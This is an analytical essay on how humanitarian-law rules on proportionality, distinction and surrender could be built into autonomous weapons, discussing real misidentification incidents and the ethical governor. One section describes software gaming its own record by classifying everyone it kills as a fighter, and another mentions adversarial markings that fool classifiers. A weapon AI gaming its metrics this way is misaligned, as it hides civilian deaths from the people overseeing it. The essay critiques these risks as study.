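But his choices show only what he is willing to accept, which may be too much. His limits also won't apply to the next tank. The ICRC points out that the advantage of destroying identical objects can differ, depending on the wider military situation. Destroying a tank at a crossroads that the enemy needs tonight may be worth far more than destroying the same tank a week later, after the front has moved on. A value of M that an engineer sets in a factory can't reflect this.

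Joseph Holland, a NATO legal officer whom Noll quotes, accepts that there will never be a formula or a "proportionometer". He still considers the rule useful because it requires a reasonable commander to decide honestly and competently, even if reasonable commanders sometimes disagree. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law adds that the rule is meant to make armed forces work out where the limit lies in each situation, and that a court can apply it afterwards. These are good defences of the rule when people apply it. With an autonomous weapon, however, the officer can't judge each situation as it arises, so he has to judge every possible strike in advance or give the machine a value for w.

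The American lawyer Samuel Estreicher avoids the problem by denying that the rule requires any balancing. He thinks it only forbids using more force than is necessary to achieve a concrete military objective. This reading would be easier to program, since the software could look for the smallest warhead that would achieve the objective. But Noll objects that it would justify any number of civilian deaths, as long as the objective required them.

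*In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up to the experiment, suggests considering the rule in terms of virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character of the person acting. That might help in training officers, but it doesn't give a programmer anything to compute.

### Fixed numbers in practice

Armies do use numbers when planning strikes, however. Staff may estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, and a more senior officer has to approve the strike if the estimate exceeds a set figure. The US military has called this figure a non-combatant casualty cut-off value.

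Such a threshold determines who makes the decision, not whether the attack is proportionate. If the figure is ten, a strike that would kill nine civilians to destroy an empty lorry is below it but surely excessive, while one that would kill twelve to stop a battery from shelling a city is above it but may be lawful. Human planners can treat the threshold as a reason to examine a strike more closely. A weapon that acts alone has nobody to refer the case to, so the number becomes either a ban on strikes above it or a permission for those below it. The threshold would do some good as an additional limit, but if it replaced the judgement about proportionality, it would allow the weapon to repeat excessive strikes like the one on the lorry.

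*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) gives an example of fixed weights in software, using simulated rescue vehicles instead of weapons. One vehicle scores each situation by adding 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person aboard. It subtracts 100 for each death, as well as points for time and exposure to hazards. A death counts as much as 100 units of time only because the programmers chose those weights.

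In their example, the vehicle sets out to rescue John, makes a detour to pick up Sheila, and reaches John too late. To decide on the detour, it compares its present situation with the one just after it picks up Sheila, so the comparison leaves out John's death if he dies later. A weapon that scored its strikes this way might ignore patients who will die when a hospital's generator runs out of fuel next week.

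### A goal and a side constraint

Better weights would not solve every problem. Suppose five civilians are waiting at a bus stop where an enemy shell is about to land. A sixth is sitting on a wall across the road, out of danger. An autonomous weapon can't stop the shell, but if it shoots the man on the wall, the others will run and survive. A weapon told to minimise civilian deaths would shoot him. The principle of distinction forbids this because it would be an attack on a civilian.

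The American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished between treating respect for rights as a goal, which means trying to minimise violations by everyone, and treating rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal. He took the second view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains. On this view, A may not kill B even if this is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z. A would still commit a wrong by killing B, even though it would prevent three wrongs by W.

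Many philosophers find this paradoxical. If killing is wrong because death is bad, then one death should be better than three. Nozick denies that the wrongness of killing comes from adding up bad results. People sometimes accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, but then the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. The six people on the road do not form a larger being that gives up one part to save the rest, so the man on the wall would lose the only life he has for the benefit of others.

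Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold when breaking one would prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises him for not explaining why rights should otherwise always prevail over people's welfare. Article 51(2) applies "in all circumstances", so it is closer to a side constraint with no exception for catastrophe. It protects the man on the wall even if his death would save five thousand people.

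### Harm the weapon causes and harm it allows

Drafters can make the condition more like a side constraint by limiting it to harm the weapon itself causes. Under "no civilian is harmed by this weapon", the weapon may not shoot the man on the wall, and the deaths from the enemy's shell don't violate the condition.

*Duty and Doubt*, a work on how to act on duties under uncertainty, holds that people must attend first to their own wrongdoing instead of minimising everyone's. A condition that counts only the weapon's own victims partly follows this principle, but it still lets the weapon kill one civilian to avoid killing others. Suppose the weapon itself fired the shell, at a tank that has since driven away. If told to minimise the civilian deaths it causes, the weapon would again shoot the man on the wall, because one victim is fewer than five. To rule this out, the drafters have to constrain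 each shot separately, as in "no shot by this weapon may harm a civilian".

Whoever writes the rules also has to decide what counts as causing harm. A common test is whether the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose two weapons hit the power line to a hospital at the same moment, and either hit would have cut it. The patients would still have died if only one weapon had struck, so by this test neither weapon caused the deaths. If the hospital has two lines and each weapon cuts one, both strikes are causes, but each weapon may have been unable to predict what the other would do. The condition therefore has to apply to the officer or army using both weapons, as well as to each weapon.

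Other people's choices make causation harder to settle. If the enemy shells a village in revenge for a strike, the villagers would have lived had the weapon not fired, and the officer may have foreseen the shelling, but the enemy chose to do it. If the condition counts these deaths, an enemy can stop any attack by threatening to kill civilians in response. But if it excludes all harm that involves another person's choice, it also leaves out patients who die because a frightened driver refuses to deliver fuel to a hospital that has lost power.

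Limiting the condition to harm the weapon causes also removes any reason to prevent harm from other sources. For example, suppose an interceptor can stop a missile that is about to kill 200 people in a city, but the debris will kill one person on the outskirts. Under an absolute ban on causing harm, the interceptor must let the missile through. The law would probably allow the interception, since the expected harm is incidental and small compared with the attack it stops. Nozick's objection to using one person for others also has less force here, because the plan would work just as well if nobody lived where the debris falls. The objection has more force in the case of the man on the wall, because shooting him is what makes the others run.

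A weapon that fails to act doesn't always merely allow harm. If a weapon launches a missile at a troop bus, civilians then board the bus, and the weapon doesn't abort the strike, the missile still kills them. It would be strange to say that the weapon only allowed their deaths. Article 57 treats the failure to cancel as a separate breach if cancelling was feasible. The case is less clear if the interceptor stops working. It hasn't fired at anyone, but families may have moved back to the city because they were relying on it. A rule about harm caused by the weapon doesn't require the operators to keep it running, so the drafters would have to add that duty.

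### Meeting the condition on paper

A condition on the world is about facts, but an army checks it against records, and it can be easier to change the records than the facts. Suppose a commander orders that civilians make up no more than 15% of the people a weapon kills. After 100 deaths, investigators have identified 60 fighters and 10 civilians, and don't know who the other 30 were. If the army counts the unidentified dead as fighters, the civilian share is 10% and the weapon has met the condition, but if it counts them as civilians, the share is 40%.

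Article 50(1) requires an army to presume that people are civilians in cases of doubt. An army that applies this presumption when it fires but drops it when it counts the dead can make a weapon look much more accurate than it is. An army can also widen the category of fighter before the weapon fires, for example to include every man of military age in a certain district. Everyone the weapon kills is then classified as a fighter, and the same people die as if there had been no rule. Sorting people by age and location replaces the legal category with a cruder one, even if the people in it are still called "fighters".

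This can happen without anybody trying to deceive. Suppose engineers tune the software to reduce recorded civilian deaths, and the record comes from the software's own classifications. The software could then reduce the recorded number to zero by classifying everyone it kills as a fighter. To avoid this, someone has to establish who the dead were without relying on the weapon's data.

An army can also adjust the record under the probabilistic and weighing versions. If its weapon has used up its 1% allowance, the army can end the deployment on paper and start a new one an hour later with a fresh allowance. If a strike fails the proportionality calculation, planners can double their estimate of the target's military value, which doubles the number of civilian deaths they may accept. They can also stop looking for victims after a day, so anyone who dies later of wounds or dirty water is not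 counted.

Drafters can make the count of civilian deaths harder to manipulate by fixing the definitions, period and counting method before the weapon is activated, and by counting unidentified victims as civilians. Counting them this way may overstate civilian deaths, but it gives the army a reason to find out who the victims were. A ban on firing at people is less vulnerable to reclassification, because shooting anyone breaks the ban, whether the victim is recorded as a civilian or a fighter.

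## Can a weapon tell whether the condition holds?

An autonomous weapon can act only on an estimate of a fact such as "no civilian is within the blast radius". Its software produces the estimate from sensor readings and from data that people loaded beforehand. In practice the guarded rule becomes "fire only if the software estimates that no civilian is within the blast radius". A state-based rule depends on estimates too, because an officer who has to keep civilians from harm must estimate, before he activates the weapon, who will come down the road.

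Even the ban on firing at people requires the weapon to detect people. Engineers can leave human outlines out of the target profile, but a heat profile for small vehicles might also match several people sitting round a fire. To comply with the ban, the weapon needs a person detector that overrides the match. If the detector misses people in one such encounter out of 50, the weapon will break the ban about 20 times in 1,000. Still, detecting a person is much easier than detecting a fighter, because it involves no judgement about who the person is or what he intends.

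### What sensors measure and what the law depends on

Whether the law protects someone depends on their status, conduct and sometimes intention. The software has to infer these from the physical things sensors measure, such as heat, shape, movement and sound.

| What a sensor can pick up | What the software might infer | What the law depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A warm shape about the size of a human body | A person | Whether this is a civilian, a combatant or someone hors de combat |
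| A gun-shaped object next to the body | An armed person | Whether he is a fighter, or a civilian with a gun for his own protection |
| Two raised arms | A gesture | Whether he is clearly expressing an intention to surrender |
| A body lying still | A person on the ground | Whether he is taking aim, taking cover or unconscious |
| The heat and outline of a bus | A bus | Who is aboard and what the bus is being used for |
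| A red cross on a roof | A medical building | Whether the building has lost its protection |

*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow 2015) suggests that a machine might identify enemy troops by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This might work well at a front line where every armed person is a soldier, but in a civil war it would also pick out a shopkeeper guarding his shop with a gun.

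*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that combining radar, sound and thermal imaging can greatly reduce mistaken attacks on civilian objects. Wood notes that some anti-tank weapons search for a particular sound or ground vibration, so they can mistake construction vehicles for tanks. A thermal camera might correct some of those mistakes. But a second sensor only adds physical measurements, and no measurement of a bus's engine will show whether the passengers are soldiers.

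### False alarms when targets are rare

Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 20 of whom are fighters. A classifier labels 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters, but also 5% of the 980 civilians, or 49 people. Of the 68 people it flags, 72% are civilians.

The classifier's accuracy is 95%, but a person it has flagged is far more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. This happens because civilians are so much more numerous that a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among fighters. In general, if b is the share of targets in the population, d the share of targets that the classifier detects, and f the share of non-targets that it flags by mistake, then

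share of flags that are wrong = (1 − b)f ÷ [(1 − b)f + bd].

The table applies this to the town, to a front line that most civilians have left, and to a search for 20 tanks among 1,000 vehicles. All the figures are invented.

| | Town | Front line | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets among 1,000 | 20 fighters | 900 fighters | 20 tanks |
| False alarms among non-targets | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Targets flagged | 19 | 855 | 19 |
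| Non-targets flagged | 49 | 5 | About 1 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 72% | 0.6% | About 5% |

Tanks are as rare in this example as fighters are in the town. The result is better only because tanks look so unlike other vehicles that the classifier mistakes just one in 1,000 other vehicles for a tank. To do as well in the town, the classifier there would have to mistake civilians for fighters about 50 times less often.

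A commander who hears that a weapon is "95% accurate" may assume that 95% of the people it flags will be fighters. The true share is higher at the front line but far lower in the town, where the presumption that doubtful cases are civilian should rule out a strike based on the flag alone. Each civilian has the same 5% chance of being flagged in both places, including someone who stayed behind at the front, where the weapon's overall record looks excellent.

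Designers could make the weapon fire only when two readings agree. If the readings were independent, it would flag about 18 fighters and between two and three civilians in the town, so only 12% of its flags would be wrong. But the readings are unlikely to be independent. In Wood's command centre, the drone mistakes a cleaner's mop for a rifle, and it may well make the same mistake a second later.

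### What tests of recognition measure

Armies rarely publish error rates for their weapons. Researchers publish test results for ordinary object detectors, but these tests often cover only the easier part of the task. VisDrone, a public collection of drone images used to compare detectors, has labels for pedestrians, cars, buses and trucks, but not for fighters or people who are surrendering. A detector that did well on it might be useful for enforcing a ban on firing at people, but a commander couldn't judge from its score whether it could follow the rule "fire only at fighters".

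Sparrow wrote in 2015 that even the best computer vision couldn't reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving system in natural light. The software has improved enormously since then, so his general judgement is out of date, but his reasons for expecting battlefields to be harder than other places, such as smoke, fog and changing light, still apply. Wood claims that machines can already recognise uniforms. He cites works from 2016 and 2020 but doesn't give an error rate.

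A weapon's performance depends on more than its classifier. The ICRC lists four things that must go right: the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, the sensor detects the relevant features, the software triggers the strike correctly, and the munition hits what the software selected. If each went right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all four would go right only 92% of the time.

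The ICRC also wants users to know how the time of day and the weather affect a weapon's sensors. When targets are rare, a small drop in accuracy can matter a great deal. If fog raised the false alarm rate for tanks from 0.1% to 2%, the weapon would flag about 20 civilian vehicles along with the 19 tanks, so about half of its targets would be wrong. The classifier would still be right about 98% of vehicles, and testers who reported only that figure would hide the problem. They therefore have to test a weapon in fog if it will operate in fog, and report mistakes about civilian vehicles separately.

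### Misidentified targets in three wars

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that intercepts aircraft and missiles. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the system's computer had classified the jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The jet's friend-or-foe signal was also not working. The battery's crew made the decision to fire, believing they were under attack.

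The following month another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The crew received an order to make the launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired autonomously as soon as they were ready, although nobody present had intended it to.

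The people who died in both cases were allied aircrew, but the same kind of error could kill the passengers of an airliner. The Patriot batteries fired because they had mistaken aircraft for missiles. Wood considers missile defence one of the easy cases for distinction because an incoming missile can only be hostile, but that helps only if the weapon has correctly identified a missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that real targets had been rare. The Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 units, which may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a tiny error rate was likely to kill somebody.

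In October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran the hospital, had given the US military its coordinates, and the hospital was on the list of sites that forces must not strike. A US military investigation found that the aircraft had taken off without that list loaded. The crew was looking for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had captured, but the coordinates they had for it led their sensors to an open field. They chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description. Shortly before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody realised they were the hospital's.

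People, not an autonomous system, selected the hospital while viewing it through sensors. A correct record existed, but it didn't reach anyone who could have used it in time. A guard against striking any site on the protected list would have saved the patients only if the list had been on the aircraft and the crew or a computer had compared it with the building they were aiming at.

The American targeting database still wrongly listed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as part of a naval facility when American missiles hit it on 28 February 2026. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers.

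Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, as Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026) reports. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. But the note went into a tool with no link to the targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Other staff reviewed the building several more times without updating the database.

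SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (2026), relaying CNN, reports that the targeting system also flagged some records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway because they were in a hurry. Much of the data behind the first targets was more than ten years old. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones like the school largely unchecked. These accounts come from anonymous officials, but they agree that the information about the site was years out of date.

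Staff at US Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and process possible targets faster. Maven provided recommendations to people and didn't choose the school by itself, and Zee News found no evidence that it malfunctioned. Some staff reportedly expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence, but it didn't. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so people had little time to check the intelligence themselves.

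In a case like Minab, a guard could have a more modest use, which is to check when someone last reviewed the target's record. Software can do this easily, even though it may be unable to determine whether a building is a school. "Strike only sites that an analyst has reviewed in the past 30 days" is a guarded rule with a condition that a machine can check almost perfectly. The Pentagon had a similar check, but it only produced a warning, which commanders could ignore. If the software had blocked the strike instead, the school would probably have been spared until somebody looked at it again. But the software would also have blocked strikes on many other targets on the first day of the war, including real military bases, so commanders would have been under pressure to relax the limit. A careless review could also have satisfied the rule, as the repeated reviews of this building show.

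### Changes between activation and strike

The Minab record had years to go out of date, but information about people and vehicles can go out of date in minutes. Suppose a vehicle's legal status has a 1% chance of changing in any given minute. The chance that it has changed at least once is about 5% after five minutes and 45% after an hour.

A weapon can reduce this risk by checking again just before impact, but only for facts that its sensors can detect. A loitering weapon could confirm that its target is a tank, but it would still have to rely on the officer's last report about who is on a bus.

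The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks and warships because their legal classification is likely to remain stable between activation and strike. Bruun and colleagues report that states differ on how far in advance users can or must carry out their legal duties, but seem to agree that the question is hard to answer in the abstract because it depends on the weapon and its surroundings. A delay of ten minutes may be too long on a road that refugees are using, while a day may be acceptable for a submarine in waters with no other traffic.

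### Recognising surrender

A soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering. Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that machines will learn to identify military targets accurately, at least in some settings, and asks whether they could also recognise surrender. He sees no reason in principle why they couldn't, but he thinks it is much harder, because the machine has to recognise what people are doing as well as what they are, for example that they have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up.

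The weapon also has to interpret these actions, since signals of surrender vary between countries and types of unit. According to Sparrow, a surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself in the enemy's power, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so obvious that overlooking it would be negligent. The machine would also need to tell real surrender from feigned surrender, because soldiers sometimes pretend to surrender in order to attack, although the law forbids it. Sparrow thinks people are good at this because their ancestors depended on working out what others were about to do.

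Wood's reply, that the law only requires a clear expression, makes the problem easier, but someone still has to show that machines can recognise the clear cases. He says they can, and that some existing weapons already do. His evidence is a claim, from articles published in 2015, that South Korean sentry guns issue spoken warnings and recognise several signs of surrender. He gives no error rate. Recognising surrender is also easier for a gun watching an empty border strip than for a drone above a trench where some men are surrendering, some are still shooting and others are wounded. The ICRC points out that a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's lines for medical help. From the air, moving towards the enemy's lines could look like an attack.

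Even if the weapon recognises surrender, it generally can't take prisoners. A soldier who puts up his hands in front of a drone may find that nobody comes to collect him. Sparrow thinks the soldier would then be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time. But if this happened often, both sides might come to suspect that every surrender to a machine was false, which Sparrow says would be disastrous. Some writers hold that a soldier can't surrender unless someone is there to accept. On that view the weapon wouldn't need to recognise surrender, but its targets would have no way to give up.

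Sparrow considers several ways round the problem. A person could approve each attack, but the weapon would then be useless where communications fail, and it would no longer be autonomous. Every military unit could carry a beacon to signal surrender, or armed forces could use autonomous weapons only in particular settings, such as under the sea. He doesn't expect any of these to solve the problem entirely. He is more worried about weapons that circle for hours and choose their own targets than about those that strike soon after launch, because the person who launches a weapon that strikes soon can take responsibility for checking whether the target has surrendered.

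### Holding fire in doubt

Designers can reduce mistakes about civilians by making the weapon hold fire unless the evidence is strong, but it will then miss more fighters. Suppose that in the town a stricter threshold cuts the number of civilians the weapon wrongly flags from 49 to one, and the number of fighters it detects from 19 to eight. The weapon then spares 48 more civilians and misses 11 more fighters. If we count only civilian lives and assume that every flag leads to a death, the stricter threshold is better unless each of those 11 fighters would go on to kill more than four civilians.

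At the front line, using the stricter of the same two thresholds instead of the looser one would spare about five more civilians but miss 495 more fighters. If the missed fighters killed more than one civilian for every 100 fighters, the stricter threshold would lead to more civilian deaths than it prevented. Soldiers whom the weapon was supposed to protect might also die. This doesn't make the looser threshold lawful, since the law requires attackers to treat people as civilians in cases of doubt. But following that rule will put an army at a much greater disadvantage in some places than in others.

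One strict version would let the weapon fire only at forces that are firing. Sparrow agrees that troops who are shooting have clearly not surrendered, and their shooting would usually also show that they are taking part in the fighting. He expects that enemy troops would soon learn to stop shooting whenever the weapon was near, which they would be entitled to do. An army might be content with this, since a weapon that stops enemy fire by flying overhead is useful. But the weapon couldn't attack troops on the march or a gun crew about to open fire, so armies would want other weapons for those tasks.

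Holding fire can be dangerous too. When a missile-defence battery detects a doubtful radar track, holding fire may let a missile reach a city, while firing may destroy an airliner. The sensible default depends on how many airliners are nearby and how long the crew has to find out more. For a drone hunting individual people, waiting is usually less risky, because the drone can keep watching and has no crew aboard to protect.

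### Machines and frightened soldiers

Human soldiers make many of these mistakes too. They shoot because they are tired, afraid or angry, and sometimes they don't check whether a man has surrendered. A machine has no fear, and it can wait for better evidence when a soldier would have to shoot to save himself. The roboticist Ronald Arkin therefore argues that machines should only have to do as well as real soldiers. Trabucco, in *Beyond the Ban*, likewise compares how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with the law.

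Kunduz and Minab give this argument some support, because people made the decisive mistakes in both cases. A computer that checked the coordinates of every target against an up-to-date list of protected sites might have prevented the attack in Kunduz. But a machine that checks lists well may still be bad at recognising surrender, so doing better than people at one task doesn't show that it would do better overall.

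Whether a machine recognises surrender well enough also depends on the standard it has to meet, and Sparrow distinguishes three. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of every 100 people who surrender, soldiers in practice spare 85, while soldiers who made every reasonable effort would spare 95. A machine that spared 90 would meet Arkin's standard, which is to do at least as well as soldiers do in practice. It would not meet the second standard, the reasonable effort that armies already expect of their soldiers. The most demanding standard is close to 100, on the grounds that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked and that machines have no obvious upper limit on their performance.

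Sparrow doesn't choose between them, although he thinks anyone who cares only about reducing the harms of war should accept the lowest. That seems right if the machine replaces those soldiers. But if an army uses it for attacks it would not otherwise have made, the people it wrongly kills are additional victims, even if its error rate is lower than the soldiers'.

A fair test would show soldiers and machines the same scenes, give them the same time to decide, and count their errors separately for civilians, wounded soldiers and people who are surrendering. The scenes would need realistic proportions of fighters and civilians, as well as smoke, darkness and damaged sensors. People who don't work for the manufacturer should decide the correct answers beforehand, and some scenes should have no clear answer, to test whether the weapon holds fire. Testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters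 with civilians, with no mistakes, to be 95% confident that the weapon wrongly selects fewer than one civilian in 1,000. The test should also include soldiers who use the software as an adviser, because that is a realistic alternative to full autonomy. Minab suggests that people may check less carefully when they expect a machine to do it.

Soldiers in an exercise know that nobody is going to kill them, so their results won't show how often frightened soldiers shoot the wrong person. Researchers need honest investigations of real attacks to learn that. The Pentagon's report on Minab had been nearly complete for several months by October 2026, when The Straits Times reported that officials intended to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest.

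## How have engineers built these rules into machines?

Once a weapon's software estimates what is in front of it, it needs a procedure for deciding whether to fire. According to Nallur, Ronald Arkin made one of the first detailed attempts to build ethical reasoning into autonomous weapons. Other engineers have since proposed simpler mechanisms, as well as ways to constrain machines that learn their own behaviour.

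### The ethical governor

In 2009 Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" with US Army funding. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The prototype sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out.

The governor receives the proposed attack, sensor data, any outside intelligence and a list of constraints. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. Its record contains its origin, its class (such as military necessity, discrimination or proportionality), an explanation in words, a condition in formal logic and a switch that turns it on or off. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. Orders for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

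The weapon may fire only if the attack passes every step:

1. People have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and there is a military need for it.
2. The sensors have classified the target with a certainty above the threshold for that mission.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation applies, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".
5. The software finds a weapon and a release point with an acceptable estimate of collateral damage.

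Steps 3 and 4 together form a guarded action rule. If F₁ to Fₘ are the conditions of the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₖ those of the obligations, the governor lets an attack through to step 5 only when

¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₖ).

The second half makes the governor stricter than the law, which permits many attacks without requiring them. The weapon never fires merely because nothing forbids it. But if an attack passes all five steps, the weapon fires, whereas a soldier might spare a retreating convoy out of pity. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues that even weapons that comply strictly with humanitarian law could be incompatible with its humanitarian ethos.

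Translating the law into logic also changed it. The written description of one prohibition bans attacks on cultural property, but the logical condition is that the target is *near* a cultural landmark. The prohibition therefore protects a tank parked beside a museum, which the law might not. The description of another prohibition bans all attacks on civilian hospitals, leaving out the exception for hospitals that the enemy uses to commit harmful acts.

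Step 5 adds a prediction about the world, an estimate of the harm an attack would do. The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release points. It discards any that would break a prohibition and picks the one with the least estimated harm. A table sets how much collateral damage is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity: none at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. If the estimate is too high, the software tries a less effective weapon, and if none are left, it blocks the attack.

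The engineers describe the table's values as purely hypothetical, and the law doesn't supply real ones. Level 5 has no upper limit, so it would permit strikes that the proportionality rule forbids.

### What the demonstrations showed

The engineers tested the governor on a simulated drone with four missiles and two 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in an area where it was permitted to attack. The control software proposed a strike, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and reported that reason.

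In another scenario an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats full of people and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a bomb that would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the strike because the mission's level of necessity permitted a small amount of collateral damage.

The search stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result, so it doesn't necessarily find the least harmful attack. In the simulation, which used invented statistics, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A missile had a 20% chance but could harm civilians only within 20 feet. If the missiles' chances were independent, firing all four would have succeeded about 59% of the time, perhaps without damaging the taxi. A commander might reasonably prefer the bomb, but Article 57 requires him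 to consider weapons that would spare civilians, and the governor's search stopped before it reached the missiles.

The simulation supplied the governor with the facts that the target was an enemy convoy and the nearby building was a hospital, so the scenarios didn't test perception. The designers said they were assuming that accurate target recognition would become possible, and they hadn't settled how the software should combine conflicting evidence. The demonstrations therefore show that the governor can apply its rules to correct information, but not that it would protect civilians in real operations.

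Missing information affects the steps differently. If the sensors don't recognise a tank, the attack fails step 2 and the weapon doesn't fire. But if they miss a hospital, nothing triggers the prohibition on striking near one, and the attack can go ahead. Moyes sees this danger in rules with an "unless".

### Who may override it

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan add a program called a responsibility advisor. Before a mission, the operator must confirm that he has the right training, read what ethicists concluded about similar missions, and then tick a box for every obligation that could lead the weapon to fire. This records that he accepted the rule "Enemy convoys must be engaged", though he can't know which convoys will come by.

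The machine may never override a prohibition by itself. A human may do so after the machine warns of the consequences and the human accepts responsibility. Arkin and colleagues take this from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who considers overriding the laws of war only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe".

*Additional Protocol I* contains no such exception to the ban on attacking civilians, so an operator who used an override to attack them would be breaking the law. He would have a better case for overriding the prohibition that protected the soldiers in the cemetery, which seems stricter than the law. But the record for that prohibition lists the laws of war as its origin, so he couldn't tell from the record that the engineers had widened it.

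### After the governor

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin calls first steps such as the governor "very preliminary" and lists "daunting problems", among them telling combatants from noncombatants. He argues for continuing largely because of how soldiers behave. In a 2006 US Army survey, about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. These figures show that soldiers' conduct could improve a lot, but not that a robot would do better.

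Nallur describes two later approaches, neither developed for weapons. In 2016 Dennis and colleagues checked the plans of an autonomous aircraft using model checking, a way of proving mathematically what a system can do. They verified that the aircraft would always select a plan that raised no ethical concerns or, if there was none, the plan that raised the fewest. The proof covers only the context the designers had foreseen.

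In 2018 Vanderelst and Winfield gave a small humanoid robot a "consequence engine", which is closer to a state-based constraint. Every few seconds it predicted how the robot's plan would affect the robot and its surroundings. If it predicted harm to a human, it interrupted the plan and set new goals. The robot relied on numerical penalties for each kind of harm, and Nallur warns that a single typing error in the code could reverse the robot's priorities.

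### A weapon that can only hold back

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call the governor "maximally just" because it is designed to work out everything that is permissible, including what is proportionate. They expect such complex reasoning to introduce fatal errors, so they propose a "minimally just" weapon that only checks for reasons not to strike.

People choose the target and order the attack. The weapon then checks the target area for a short list of protected things that engineers fixed in advance, such as a red cross, a known hospital or religious site, or a sign of surrender. If it recognises one that the planners didn't expect, it carries out a failsafe instruction instead of the attack. Otherwise it attacks. It also keeps a log for later review. The rule has the form "strike the assigned target unless you recognise something on the list".

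The governor is supposed to ensure that every attack is permissible, while the minimally just weapon is supposed only to catch some of the mistakes that people make. An attack it allows may still be unlawful for a reason that isn't on its list. The weapon also doesn't choose targets, so an army could fit the mechanism to an ordinary guided missile.

Adding it to the autonomous weapon on the road might protect the ambulance and the surrendering soldier, but it would not protect the civilians on the bus, who carry no emblem and make no gesture of surrender. The governor might protect them if it could not clearly identify the bus, but not if it classified the bus with high confidence as a troop transport.

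When the simpler mechanism fails to recognise a hospital, the missile behaves as it would have without the mechanism. Adding it is therefore fairly safe, provided that commanders don't order riskier strikes because they trust it. But the mechanism can also abort lawful strikes. Suppose, using invented figures, that planners mistakenly target a protected site in one strike out of 1,000, and that the weapon recognises 80% of such sites but also aborts 1% of lawful strikes. Per 1,000 strikes, it would abort about 10 lawful ones and prevent 0.8 mistaken ones, or 12 to 13 false alarms for each mistake prevented. Saving a hospital may well be worth a dozen wasted missiles, but crews who mostly see false alarms may want to switch the mechanism off.

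An enemy could also paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that misusing the emblem is already illegal, and that armies could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. The weapon responds only to unexpected emblems so that planners can tell it to ignore one they know is false. But they can also tell it to ignore a real one, so the mechanism doesn't stop an army that has decided to attack a hospital.

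Markings designed to fool software are harder to guard against. In one experiment, researchers altered stop signs to look worn, and an image classifier read every one as a 45-mile-per-hour speed sign. Another team then showed that the signs didn't fool software that first has to locate them in a wider scene. Galliott and Scholz find it hard to imagine a trick that would work from every angle and distance, but accept that this needs more research. They want engineers to share code and images openly so that others can look for weaknesses. They present a concept and report no tests of a weapon built this way.

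### Shields for learned behaviour

Arkin and colleagues kept neural networks and similar forms of machine learning out of the governor's ethical components so that people could inspect its rules. Many modern controllers have no such rules. Engineers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward.

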